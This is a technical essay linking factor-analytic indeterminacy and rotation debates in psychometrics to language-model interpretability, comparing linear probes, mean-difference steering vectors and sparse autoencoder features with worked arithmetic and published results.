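*Factor Indeterminacy in the 1930's and the 1970's Some Interesting Parallels* (Steiger, 1979) describes how psychologists forgot this exchange as factor analysis spread, then repeated much of it in the 1970s. Schönemann and Steiger pressed Wilson's objection, while Stanley Mulaik, Roderick McDonald and Bert Green defended the factor model.

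McDonald (2003) gives the fullest defence in *Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice*. In his view, a factor is whatever a set of test items has in common. An infinite set of items of the same kind defines it, and a person's value on it is a function of their answers to the whole set. Nothing about the factor is hidden, though nobody can answer every item. McDonald argues that psychologists already rely on this idea whenever they lengthen a test, make a second version or let a computer choose different questions for each person. Without it, adding or removing a single item would change what the test measures, which he calls "a vicious particularism". He also cites Guttman's guess that 10 to 15 variables come close to an infinite set, which looks a little optimistic if loadings are around 0.7.

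But a short test can belong to more than one infinite set. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1934 that a one-factor model can fit the old tests perfectly with either of two new tests added, yet fail when both are added. Suppose one new test loads 0.8 on the factor and the other 0.4. If one factor explains all the correlations, the new tests should correlate 0.32. But if there is also a second factor and the old loadings are unchanged, their correlation could be anywhere between −0.23 and 0.87.

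Mulaik and McDonald (1978) grant in *The Effect of Additional Variables on Factor Indeterminacy* that even "determinate" solutions are not unique. McDonald later considers two infinitely long tests that each fit the same original items. The lowest possible correlation between them is again Guttman's number, 2R² − 1, which therefore also measures how far two people could diverge if they extended the same short test in different ways.

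For example, one psychologist might extend an anxiety questionnaire with items such as "I feel anxious when I am alone", and another with items such as "I feel anxious when I am in a crowd". Extraversion would affect answers to the two sets of added items in opposite directions. McDonald thinks this would do little harm, because an analysis of the separate items would reveal the second factor. He dismisses critics who can't show how rival factors would arise from real measurements. He says he knows of no researcher who has found two real variables that both fit as the cause behind one set of items. But he admits he doesn't know how to construct the extreme case deliberately, and so doesn't know how to avoid it.

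### Steiger's charge of circularity

Steiger objects that nobody has defined the infinite set without circular reasoning. The defence also assumes that the factors behind the present tests will be behind tests not yet written. Steiger thinks new tests will almost certainly not fit the old factors, and that the combined set will have different factors.

Mulaik proposed a series of studies, each with more tests, to check whether the earlier factors hold up. Steiger replies that if they do, the factor is still only as determinate as the largest study makes it, and if they don't, the analyst can always say that the new tests came from the wrong domain or that the people were different.

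Johnson gives an example of how hard it can be to say whether a test belongs with others. In four tests, people rotate objects in their minds, and in a fifth they work out where they are standing after a walk through a town. The factor behind all five might be the same ability that was behind the first four or a broader spatial one, and there may be no fact about which it is.

The charge holds if a researcher admits tests to the domain because they fit the factor, but not if the domain is defined independently of the factor. For example, "additions of two whole numbers" describes an unlimited set of items without mentioning a factor, so it remains an open question whether one factor explains the answers. McDonald asks for a definition of this kind and admits that some subjects have only a limited number of items, such as the keys of Beethoven's nine symphonies. But the researcher supplies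 the definition, so by relying on it McDonald concedes that the original data didn't determine the factor.

Researchers also disagree about what makes a variable the factor. Critics such as Michael Maraun, who reopened the dispute in 1996, hold that the model's equations are the only test, so every variable that satisfies them is a common factor. Others think that there is one factor with unknown values and that regression scores estimate it. *Factor Indeterminacy as Metrological Uncertainty* (2019) is close to the second view. It treats the indeterminacy as measurement uncertainty in the sense used in the physical sciences, which is broader than random error and distinct from systematic error, and warns that the indeterminacy blurs the link between a factor and the concept it is meant to measure.

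In *How to improve the regression factor score predictor*, Beauducel, Hilger and Weide (2025) also assume that factor scores are indeterminate, and they judge a score by its correlation with the factor. For the three tests this correlation is about 0.88, which seems more reassuring than 0.53.

### Components instead of factors

Steiger's own preference is to give up common factors and use components, which, as weighted sums of the measured variables, have no arbitrary part.

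He compares naming a factor to explaining a dish, which a cook does by listing the ingredients and their amounts. Everything an analyst knows about a factor is in the regression score, and the score weights show which tests go into that score and in what amounts. People nevertheless name factors after the tests with large loadings. Loadings and score weights usually suggest the same name, but they can suggest different ones. His comparison is another argument for the view that a concept vector is a score weight.

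But a component can't explain all the correlations among the measurements, as a common factor is meant to. Johnson proves that no weighted sum of the measurements can be a common factor. Removing a common factor from three tests must leave three uncorrelated parts, which already take up all three dimensions of the data, so a factor that is uncorrelated with them needs a fourth. In the three-test example, removing the regression score from the tests leaves correlations of −0.69, −0.49 and −0.29 among them, whereas removing a common factor leaves none. Johnson concludes that a linear model can explain all the correlations or be determinate, but not both.

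Components also change whenever the set of tests changes, and McDonald objects to this particularism. Steiger is less troubled by it because he expects the common factors to change too. He also reports that Wayne Velicer and coworkers compared the two methods in a broad range of situations and usually found no substantial difference between the solutions.

### Which concepts in a network have the gap

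The output of a probe, w'h, is a component, so the data determine it. A concept that comes with labels is also determinate. If someone has marked every review as positive or negative, the labels fix which variable the researcher means, and the probe's mistakes are ordinary prediction errors.

The gap appears when the concept is supposed to lie behind the activations and nobody can observe it separately. For example, a researcher can look up whether a statement is true, but can't directly observe whether a language model takes it to be true. Inferring this from the model's activations is like Spearman's inference of general intelligence from test scores.

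Two variables that share an accurate probe can still differ considerably. If the two classes are equally common and Gaussian with the same covariance matrix, and their average scores are D standard deviations apart, a probe's R² with the concept is D²/(D² + 4). Sadeghi and Becker's best sentiment probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, which corresponds to a D of about 2.5 to 2.9 and an R² of 0.61 to 0.68. Two variables with the same loading vector and the same best probe could therefore have a correlation as low as 0.21 to 0.36. This caused no difficulty for Sadeghi and Becker because their reviews had labels, but with an unlabelled concept, it would be impossible to tell from either vector which of the two variables it belonged to.

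A network limits the choice of factor more than a test-taker does. Verbal ability may exist apart from any test, but later layers of a network can use only what is in the activations, at this token or others. If the network uses the concept, the concept's remainder must therefore be a function of the activations rather than random.

Such a remainder can still be uncorrelated with h, because correlation measures only linear relationships. For example, a coordinate that varies symmetrically around zero is uncorrelated with its square, even though it determines the square completely. A nonlinear score may therefore capture what a linear one misses.

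Spearman's remedy is also easier to apply in a network, since a researcher can add thousands of coordinates from other layers. But Thomson's problem still applies. Added coordinates might shift a supposed truth factor towards confident wording if they come from an earlier layer, or towards agreeing with the user if they come from a later one, even though each set fits the original coordinates.

The same concept may also affect different texts differently. Beauducel and colleagues discuss this problem in people, who may solve the same task using different traits, some relying on intelligence and others not. A single covariance matrix can't show such differences, and ignoring them can make factor scores less accurate.

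### More features than coordinates

The problem is more severe in a sparse autoencoder whose dictionary has more features (m) than h has coordinates (d). If the dictionary reconstructs h perfectly, then h = Fc, where F now contains the m decoder directions and c contains the feature strengths. This leaves m unknowns and only d measurements.

By this reference's own arithmetic, linear scores capture on average only d/m of each feature's variance, if the features are uncorrelated and F has full rank. With every feature scaled to variance 1, Σ is FF' and the regression scores are

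ĉ = F'(FF')⁻¹h = F'(FF')⁻¹Fc = Πc

The matrix Π = F'(FF')⁻¹F is a projection, so applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. The covariance matrix of ĉ is therefore also Π, and each feature's R² is its diagonal entry in Π. Changing the order in which two matrices are multiplied does not change the sum of the product's diagonal entries, so the sum for Π equals the sum for (FF')⁻¹FF', which is the d × d identity matrix. The R² values therefore add up to d, and their average over m features is d/m. The R² values in the three-test example add up to 3 for the same reason.

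With eight features per coordinate, the average R² is 1/8. The values 2ĉ − c reconstruct every activation as exactly as c does, and their correlations with the matching features in c average 2/8 − 1 = −0.75.

Linear scores can capture a much larger or smaller share of an individual feature's variance than the average across features. If one of three features in two dimensions has a direction at right angles to the other two, linear scores capture all of its variance, while the other two share the remaining dimension. Correlations among features can raise or lower the average, and any reconstruction error adds further unknowns.

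### How sparsity can make the features determinate

The rival values 2ĉ − c are a poor candidate for what the network represents, because they are nonzero for almost every feature on almost every input. Sparse autoencoders are based on the assumption that only a few features are active at a time, which can be enough to determine a unique solution.

For example, three features in two dimensions could have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). These directions add up to zero, so raising all three strengths by the same amount doesn't change the activation h. The activation (1, 0) could come from strengths such as (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 1) or (0, −1, −1). The linear scores for this activation are (0.67, −0.33, −0.33), and the R² of the scores is two thirds for each feature.

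If strengths are never negative and at least one feature is off in every input, only (1, 0, 0) qualifies. Subtracting the smallest linear score from all three recovers it, giving 0.67 + 0.33 = 1 for the first feature and 0 for the others. This step isn't linear, because which score is smallest depends on the input. If instead each feature is on in 10 percent of inputs, independently of the others, all three are on in one input out of 1,000, and the rule is exact for the rest.

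A similar result holds for larger dictionaries. If every set of 2k directions is linearly independent, then h can come from at most one combination of k or fewer features. If there were two, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2k directions that sums to zero, which linear independence rules out.

Searching through all combinations of features would take far too long, so a sparse autoencoder's encoder computes one weighted sum for each feature and sets weak values to zero. To see why this can work, suppose a dictionary has 16,384 features with random directions in 2,048 dimensions, and 20 of them are active at a time with strength 1. The dot product of h with a feature's direction is then about 1 if the feature is on and about 0 if it is off, and interference from the other features has a standard deviation of 0.10. A cut-off at 0.5 is five standard deviations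 from both values, so errors are very rare.

But without the cut-off, the same dot products have an R² of only 0.11 with the feature. The feature is on in one input out of about 820, so its variance is tiny, and the slight interference on all the other inputs outweighs it. Detection can therefore be almost perfect even when the linear R² is low.

This depends on the features being sparse. With 500 active features instead of 20, the interference has a standard deviation of 0.49, and the cut-off wrongly marks about one in six inactive features as active. Features with similar directions are also easy to confuse. If two directions have a cosine of 0.95, an activation containing one unit of the first feature is only 0.32 away from an activation containing one unit of the second, so a small reconstruction error can replace one feature with the other.

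Sparsity, like McDonald's infinite set of items, is thus an assumption from outside the data that selects one of many solutions. If the network had used the strengths (2, 1, 1) in the small example, the rule would still have returned (1, 0, 0), and the reconstruction would still have been perfect. The calculations also take the dictionary's directions as known, whereas a sparse autoencoder has to learn them from the activations, and two training runs may learn different ones.

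## Does the direction that best detects a concept also best change it?

The four views have different implications for steering a language model. If a concept vector is a loading, the vector to add to the activations is the mean difference. If it is a score weight, adding a probe's weights should work, and researchers often do this. If a concept needs both vectors, the best detector and the best steering vector should differ. If the data don't determine the concept, quite different vectors may steer equally well.

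### What later layers respond to

Adding a small vector δ to the activation h changes the log odds of one output against another by about r'δ, where r is the gradient of the log odds with respect to h. Each entry of r measures how strongly a small change in the corresponding entry of h affects the log odds for that input. As noted for middle layers, r need not match the loading vector a or the probe weights w.

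In the earlier deception-monitor example, the loading vector was (2, 0) and the Fisher weights were (1, −0.8), with formality in the second coordinate. Scaled to length 1, these become (1, 0) and (0.78, −0.62). Suppose later layers read formality from the second coordinate and read deception in one of two ways.

| Later layers' weights for deception | Vector added | Change in deception as read | Change in formality as read |
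|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Loading | 1.00 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | Probe | 0.78 | −0.62 |
| (1, −0.8) | Loading | 1.00 | 0 |
| (1, −0.8) | Probe | 1.28 | −0.62 |

Adding the probe's weight vector changes deception more than adding the loading does if later layers use those same weights. But it always changes formality too, so a researcher who can tolerate only small side effects should add the loading.

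The loading can also fail. Suppose deception raises a third coordinate by 0.2 and the model's answer depends only on that coordinate. Adding a loading vector of length 1 then moves that coordinate by only 0.1.

If δ'Gδ measures the side effect of a small displacement δ, a displacement along G⁻¹r changes the log odds most for a given side effect. Dual steering follows this rule at the last layer, where r is a difference between word vectors. The rule includes neither the loadings a nor the score weights w. One reason to expect loadings to do fairly well anyway is that, during training, a network processes many pairs of activations that differ by roughly a, and gradient descent adjusts the later layers to such differences. Differences along w have no similar role in training.

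### Comparing two directions

*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), by Kenneth Li and colleagues, describes a way to make a model's answers more truthful by shifting the outputs of selected attention heads. Li and colleagues found that shifting along the difference between the average outputs for true and false statements could steer the model better than shifting along the weights of a probe trained to tell them apart. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark also found that the mean difference could steer better than the direction from logistic regression, although the two were about equally accurate at telling true statements from false ones.

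*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) instead reflected each activation through the average activation along the probe's direction. Of the directions tested, the mean difference again influenced the output most.

These studies favour the loading view, but they compared a few fixed directions at chosen strengths. A direction could do best because it disturbed the model more, and a direction between the probe and the mean difference might have worked better than either.

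### From the probe to the mean difference in small steps

Sadeghi and Becker dealt with both problems. They tested the mean difference d and 13 probes of the earlier form (S + λI)⁻¹d, 14 directions in all. The probe's direction approaches that of d as λ grows. λ ranged from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, where τ is the average variance per coordinate.

Sadeghi and Becker tested LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For truthfulness, they used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions with true and false answers. They measured the steering effect as the rise in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one, on 409 questions not used to compute the directions. For sentiment, they gave the model the first 24 words of a Yelp review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and measured the effect as the rise in the log odds of eight positive words, such as "great", against eight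 negative ones, such as "terrible".

They steered along each direction at six strengths and worked out how much it changed the concept at a fixed level of side effects. They measured side effects as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-word predictions with and without steering, after each of 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences.

In all six combinations of model and concept, detection was best near λ = τ, but steering was best at λ between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference. For each combination, Sadeghi and Becker found the range of directions within one standard error of the best for detection, and the same range for steering. The steering range always lay entirely on the mean-difference side of the detection range.

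The table gives steering effects as multiples of the mean difference's effect. The "tuned" direction is the one that steered best on half of the held-out texts, and its effect was measured on the other half. The last two columns come from a repeat of the experiment with matched texts.

| Concept and model | λ = τ | Tuned | λ = τ, matched | Tuned, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 0.21 | 1.01 | 0.29 | 1.04 |
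| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.19 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.30 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 0.76 | 1.31 | 0.22 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 1.56 | 0.34 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.54 | 0.99 |

For truthfulness, the first two columns match the loading view's prediction. A nearly optimal probe had only 21 to 64 percent of the mean difference's effect, and no direction was clearly better than the mean difference. For sentiment, however, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and the tuned direction was 27 to 56 percent better.

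Much of the sentiment result arose because Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from the first 120 words of each review but steered on the short prompts. When they used the short prompts for both, the tuned direction's advantage disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank in Qwen, and the effect of the probe at λ = τ fell to between 22 and 54 percent of the mean difference's effect. A loading computed from the reviews evidently isn't quite right for the position where the steering takes place.

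For truthfulness in Gemma, by contrast, the probe at λ = τ steered 30 percent better than the mean difference with matched prompts. These prompts left out an instruction, and without it the mean difference lost two thirds of its effect. The best steering directions, from 3τ to 10τ, were still closer to the mean difference than the best detectors were. This ordering is therefore much better established than any rule that one should steer with the mean difference.

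### Why the probe steers weakly

Sadeghi and Becker explain most of the pattern by assuming that a push affects the model's behaviour only through its component along the mean difference. A direction's relative effect is then its cosine with the mean difference, multiplied by how much harder one can push along it than along the mean difference for the same side effect. Near the probe end, the cosine was 0.25 to 0.46, and one could push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard. This predicts 33 to 63 percent of the mean difference's effect at λ = τ. Across the 14 directions, the correlation between predicted and measured effects ranged from 0.91 to 1.00.

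In terms of the gradient, the calculation treats r as parallel to the mean difference, which resembles the alignment between input-side and output-side vectors that Jiang and colleagues derived for the last layer. But r can't be exactly parallel to the mean difference. For sentiment at 100τ, the predicted values were 1.12 for LLaMA and 1.19 for Qwen, while the measured values were 1.29 and 1.51, so some of the effect came from a component at right angles to the mean difference.

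Results from Gemma count against the view that a concept vector is a score weight, because they show that a vector can change a concept even when it barely detects it. Gemma's mean difference detected truthfulness with an AUROC of only 0.60 and sentiment with 0.63, where guessing gives 0.50, but it still steered both.

### Other layers and a third concept

Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, with six directions instead of 14. The best steering range was closer to the mean difference than the best detection range was in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, though the two ranges overlapped in four of the 59. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where the mean difference didn't steer at all. They also tried turning the activation towards a direction instead of adding the direction to it. The two ranges were in the same order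 in the four cases where this produced a large enough side effect to compare.

Steering success depended on the layer much more than detection did. In LLaMA, the best truthfulness probe had an AUROC of 0.946 at layer 10 and 0.937 at layer 28 of 32, so the late activations still contained the information. But the effect of pushing activations along the mean difference fell from 0.455 to 0.011 between those layers, so at layer 28 it hardly changed the answer.

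The split was also weaker for a third concept, "unknown", which separates questions that a model can't answer correctly from questions that it can. Adding a vector for this concept makes the model say "I don't know" more often. Sadeghi and Becker measured the effect on uncertain errors, which are wrong answers that the model repeated in at most two of five further attempts. The mean difference turned an additional 44 percent of these errors into "I don't know" in LLaMA, 30 percent in Qwen and 18 percent in Gemma. The figures for the probe were 32, 28 and 18 percent, so the two differed clearly only in LLaMA. For random directions with the same side effect, they were 7, 9 and 1 percent.

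In line with the two-vector view, they also combined the vectors, using the probe to pick out questions and adding the mean difference only for those. For the same loss of correct answers, the combination converted 29, 25 and 17 percent of uncertain errors, compared with 25, 12 and 15 percent when they steered on every question. However, picking out questions by the model's uncertainty about the first word of its answer worked better than the probe in LLaMA and about as well in Gemma.

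### Vectors trained for their effect

If neither a loading nor a score weight is guaranteed to steer well, a researcher can train a vector directly for its effect. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared such vectors with mean differences and probes. It used 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, for each of four layers in two Gemma-2 models. Each concept had 144 training texts, half with the concept and half without.

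To test steering, they added each vector while the model answered ordinary instructions. Another language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
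| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained to steer | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Vector trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The mean difference and the probe were equally good at detection, but the mean difference scored more than twice as high at steering. The detection scores may be equal only because the test was easy, since a classifier that counted words reached 0.914. Features from sparse autoencoders scored below the mean difference on both tests, though *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that they can outperform simple baselines.

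The vector trained only to steer did worst. Wu and colleagues trained it to make the example texts more likely, but the test was whether it could work the concept into a fluent answer to a new instruction. A good steering vector may therefore still exist, and the vector trained to both detect and steer did much better.

In that method, the vector's detection score for a text determines how much of the vector the model receives during training. One vector both detected and changed concepts fairly well, which counts against a strict version of the two-vector view. But Wu and colleagues didn't train a version with separate vectors for comparison. The joint vector was also worse at detection than the probe at the deepest layer tested, with an AUROC of 0.869 compared with 0.942. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked much better than using any of the vectors.

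*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compares regression probes with a direction from distributed alignment search, which is trained so that swapping the activation's component along it between two inputs changes the output as if the concept had been swapped. Probes without a penalty on their weights were nearly perpendicular to this direction, at 85 to 90 degrees. One probe with a penalty on squared weights was only 26 to 29 degrees away. This agrees with Sadeghi and Becker's results, since a larger penalty moves a probe from score weights towards loadings. The paper doesn't claim that a penalty always leads to the directions a network uses.

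### A concept that nobody could steer

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, looked for a vector that would make a model reason correctly. They trained a small model (3 million parameters) on a number puzzle. The model must combine six numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, writing out each step and going back when it reaches a dead end. It solved 71 percent of the puzzles.

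Linear probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct, with an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end of the written steps. The team then steered with probe weights, mean differences and vectors trained to make a valid answer more likely, varying the layer, the part of the network, the timing and the strength.

None of the three kinds of vector helped consistently. In tests on 256 puzzles with steering at attention heads, no setting corrected more than five wrong answers. One setting that corrected five used mean differences and spoiled four correct answers, and another used trained vectors and spoiled three. Steering with probe weights at all 22 available heads corrected three answers and spoiled seven. More frequent steering mostly spoiled more answers. The vectors did change how much the model wrote and how often it backtracked.

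A likely reason is that each puzzle needs a different arithmetic step, and no single vector can supply them all. The mean difference shows how activations differ when the model is on the right track, but good steps may cause this difference rather than result from it. A loading is an effect of the concept on the activations, and changing an effect doesn't necessarily change its causes. The two-vector view doesn't solve this either, because a separate displacement is useful only if some displacement works.

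The evidence comes from one tiny model and one kind of puzzle. Nwadike and colleagues cite studies of larger models in which steering against excessive reflection did improve accuracy. But other researchers have found similar gaps between detecting a problem and fixing it. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites a case involving agents that call software tools, in which a probe reached 99 percent but the model still failed to act.

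### When the mean difference is unreliable

A mean difference that works on average can still fail on individual inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested mean differences on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, using a LLaMA-2 chat model. Steering made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the questions, with the share ranging from 3 to 50 percent across sets.

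Each question gave two activations, one with the answer that showed the behaviour and one with the other answer. The mean difference is the average of the differences within these pairs, and one good predictor of steering success was how closely the individual differences agreed. They were about twice as long as their average in the sets that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long in the hardest, where they largely cancelled out because they pointed in different directions. The factor model assumes that a concept has the same loadings for every input. Where that is false, the mean difference averages different effects and may describe none of them well.

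Steering also worked better when the mean difference separated the two kinds of activation. Fisher's discriminant separated them completely even in sets that were hard to steer, but this is not very informative because the study used 1,000 activations with 4,096 coordinates each. With more coordinates than examples, a linear classifier can usually separate the examples even if they are labelled at random.

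The study also computed vectors from seven styles of prompt. Cosines between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but the vectors' average effects were similar and no style was consistently best. One would expect this from the formula r'δ, since many vectors of the same length have the same product with r. This result gives some support to the view that the data don't determine a unique vector. Factor indeterminacy isn't the cause, though, because the labels already fix which behaviour the researcher means.

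*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that mean differences steer more strongly at layers where the model's output weights can already pick out the concept, and that they fail to steer where only a nonlinear probe can find it. Function vectors, which make a model carry out a task such as giving the opposite of a word, don't always follow this pattern. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found that some of them worked even though applying the output weights to the activations didn't reveal the task's answer. In 93 percent of such cases, correcting for differences between layers didn't reveal it either.

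The two findings are compatible if the layers in between can turn a vector that the output weights don't respond to into one that they do. The gradient r, unlike the output weights alone, includes the effect of those layers. That effect changes with the input, so r is hard to replace with a fixed vector.

### Carrying vectors from one model to another

Loadings and score weights follow different rules when the coordinates change, and Sadeghi and Becker used this to move vectors between models. They used 12,800 neutral texts to fit a linear map M from one model's activations to another's. A displacement a in the first model becomes Ma in the second. The two models usually have different numbers of coordinates, so M has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker therefore fitted a second map in the opposite direction and used its transpose to move the probe weights.

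Transfer between three models gives six ordered pairs, or 12 cases for the two main concepts. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probe. The transferred mean differences kept 44 to 93 percent of the effect of the receiving model's own mean difference. In 11 of the 12 cases, the mean difference kept a smaller share than the probe. For "unknown", the probes kept 89 to 96 percent and the mean differences 30 to 79 percent.

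Sadeghi and Becker treat this only as a tendency. Before the experiment, they decided to count a share of at least 80 percent as strong and one below 50 percent as weak. By this standard, nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive. The cases also aren't independent, since they come from only three models. AUROC also makes the probes look good, because it changes little near its maximum. Measured by the distance between the classes in standard deviations, the probes kept 65 to 79 percent of their performance and did better than the mean differences in nine cases. The maps also fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than neutral text, which may explain part of the loss in steering.

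Using the wrong rule had a clearer effect. When Sadeghi and Becker carried probes into Gemma as if they were displacements, the probes kept at most 17 percent of their above-chance performance. When they carried Gemma's mean differences into the other two models as if they were probes, the vectors had almost no steering effect or a slightly negative one. With the correct rule, the same vectors had 62 to 81 percent of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors. This is good evidence for the two-vector view, because the same list of numbers works or fails depending on whether it is treated as a probe or a displacement.

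However, a map that only rotates activations uses the same rule for both kinds of vector. It carried probes about as well in 10 of the 12 cases and did worse only for sentiment probes going into Gemma. Sadeghi and Becker didn't test steering with it.

Two vectors can also have similar steering effects while pointing in very different directions. The sentiment mean differences that were transferred into Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own, but still had about 70 percent of its steering effect. Most of the length of Gemma's own vector seems to lie in directions that have little to do with sentiment. A low cosine between two steering vectors is therefore poor evidence that they represent different concepts.

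## Are any axes privileged, or is rotation a convention?

A researcher with labelled texts can compute a vector for one concept at a time. Without labels, the researcher has to find several directions at once from the activations, and the factor model determines only the space these directions span. This *rotational indeterminacy* matters because people name and interpret factors one axis at a time.

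### Two descriptions of the same six tests

Suppose three verbal tests load 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on verbal ability, three spatial tests have the same loadings on spatial ability, and the two abilities are uncorrelated. An analyst could also describe the same tests using general ability and a "spatial lean", which is high for people who are better at spatial tasks than verbal ones.

| Test | Verbal | Spatial | General | Spatial lean |
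|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Reading | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 | −0.49 |
| Analogies | 0.6 | 0 | 0.42 | −0.42 |
| Mental rotation | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Map reading | 0 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Paper folding | 0 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Both descriptions imply the same correlations. For vocabulary and reading, the verbal and spatial factors give 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the other two factors give 0.57 × 0.49 + 0.57 × 0.49, which is also 0.56. For vocabulary and mental rotation, both pairs of factors give zero.

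The same holds for any rotation. If F is the table of loadings and T is an orthogonal matrix, so that TT' = I, the new loadings are FT, and

(FT)(FT)' = FTT'F' = FF'

The factor values change along with the loadings, because h = Fc + e can also be written as h = (FT)(T'c) + e. Someone with a verbal ability of 1 and a spatial ability of −1 has a general ability of 0 and a spatial lean of −1.41. The predicted vocabulary score is 0.8 before and after rotation. The regression score weights change from Σ⁻¹F to Σ⁻¹FT, so vocabulary's weight of 0.52 for verbal ability becomes 0.37 for general ability and −0.37 for the spatial lean.

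Both analysts can therefore compute their loadings and score weights correctly and still disagree about what the factors are.

### Looking for zeros

Thurstone chose the axes that give the most zero loadings, a pattern he called *simple structure*. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) reprints the five rules he gave for it in 1947. Every test should have a zero loading on at least one factor, and every factor should have several zero loadings. For any pair of factors, several tests should load on one but not the other, and only a few should load on both. If there are four or more factors, many tests should load on neither factor of a pair.

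Thurstone worked by hand and plotted each pair of factors. In a convincing solution, most points lie near the origin or on two streaks extending from it along the axes. He never interpreted factors before inspecting these plots. He also wrote that his idea had met with a "storm of protest" from statisticians, who objected that all rotations fit equally well.

But a good simple structure is more than a convention. Turning two axes involves only one angle, so an analyst can always make one particular loading zero. That accounts for one of the six zeros among the verbal and spatial loadings in the table, and the other five come from the tests themselves.

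Henry Kaiser's *varimax* criterion (1958) lets a computer choose the rotation. With p tests and loadings lᵢⱼ, varimax maximizes

V = Σⱼ [ (1/p) Σᵢ lᵢⱼ⁴ − ( (1/p) Σᵢ lᵢⱼ² )² ]

The expression in brackets is the variance of the squared loadings on factor j, which is large when some loadings are big and the rest are near zero. In the example, V is 0.136 for the verbal and spatial factors and 0.007 for the other pair, and no angle gives a V above 0.136. The formula needs fourth powers because a rotation doesn't change the sum of a test's squared loadings.

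Varimax keeps the factors uncorrelated, so if verbal and spatial ability correlate 0.5, vocabulary would load 0.77 on one factor and 0.21 on the other instead of 0.8 and 0. *Oblique* rotation lets the factors correlate, so it can recover the zero loadings, but pattern and structure coefficients then differ again.

*Target rotation* brings the loadings as close as possible to values the analyst already expects. Steiger mentions an early form called Procrustes rotation. In *Pairwise Target Rotation for Factor Models*, Tuazon, Abubo and Olea (2026) require the analyst to supply only a table of how similar the test items are, for example in their wording, and rotate so that similar items have similar loadings. In their simulations, this recovered the true loadings better than standard orthogonal rotations when the similarities were a good guide to the loadings. They also point out that sparse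 loadings don't guarantee a meaningful factor, because the few items that load on it may be unrelated.

Target rotation returns the closest match to the expected loadings even when the expectation is wrong, so it can't show that the expectation was right. Confirmatory factor analysis, which Karl Jöreskog developed in 1969, is a better test. The analyst fixes certain loadings at zero before fitting the model and then checks whether it fits the data.

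Steiger suspects that once computers had made rotation easy, people lost sight of why one would expect simple structure. One reason to expect it in mental tests is that psychologists often design a test to measure a single ability, but nobody designs activation coordinates that way. If a network represents more features than it has coordinates, many coordinates must respond to several features, so their loadings will have few zeros. But most features are absent from most texts, so the factor *values* may be mostly zero even if the loadings aren't.

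### When the data determine the axes

Rotating the factors doesn't change the fit to the covariance matrix, but it can change other properties of the scores. Suppose two independent concepts each occur in 10 percent of texts, and a researcher plots their scores against each other, with zero meaning that a concept is absent. Texts with exactly one concept lie on the axes, like Thurstone's streaks. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, these texts lie on the diagonals instead, so the researcher can see that the axes are wrong. If the two factors were Gaussian with equal variances, the plot would be a round cloud and look the same from every angle.

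Rohe and Zeng explain the difference with a theorem James Clerk Maxwell published in 1860. Among independent variables, only Gaussian ones have a joint distribution that stays the same under every rotation. Factor analysts had usually drawn their conclusions from the Gaussian case, where no method can find the right axes.

The reason varimax can work in other cases involves *kurtosis*. For a variable with mean 0 and variance 1, kurtosis is the average of its fourth power. It equals 3 for a Gaussian variable and is higher for one that is usually near its average but occasionally far from it. Suppose that the factors are independent and all have kurtosis κ. Let t be an axis of length 1, with entries tⱼ on the true factors. The kurtosis of the scores along t is then

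3 + (κ − 3) Σⱼ tⱼ⁴

The squares of t's entries add up to 1, so their fourth powers add up to at most 1, and reach 1 only if t lies along one of the true factors. If κ is above 3, the true axes therefore have the highest kurtosis. If κ is exactly 3, every axis has the same kurtosis. For the two concepts that each occur in 10 percent of texts, the kurtosis is 8.1 along the true axes and 5.6 at 45 degrees. Applied to scores with equal variances, varimax picks the rotation with the highest total kurtosis.

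Rohe and Zeng also prove that any variable that is zero in more than five sixths of cases, but not in all of them, has a kurtosis above 3. This connects Thurstone's search for zeros with the condition varimax needs. But that condition could cause problems for interpretability researchers, who often balance their data so that a concept is present in half the texts. Such a concept has a kurtosis of 1. With two such concepts, rotating the axes by 45 degrees raises the kurtosis to 2, so varimax would mix the concepts instead of separating them.

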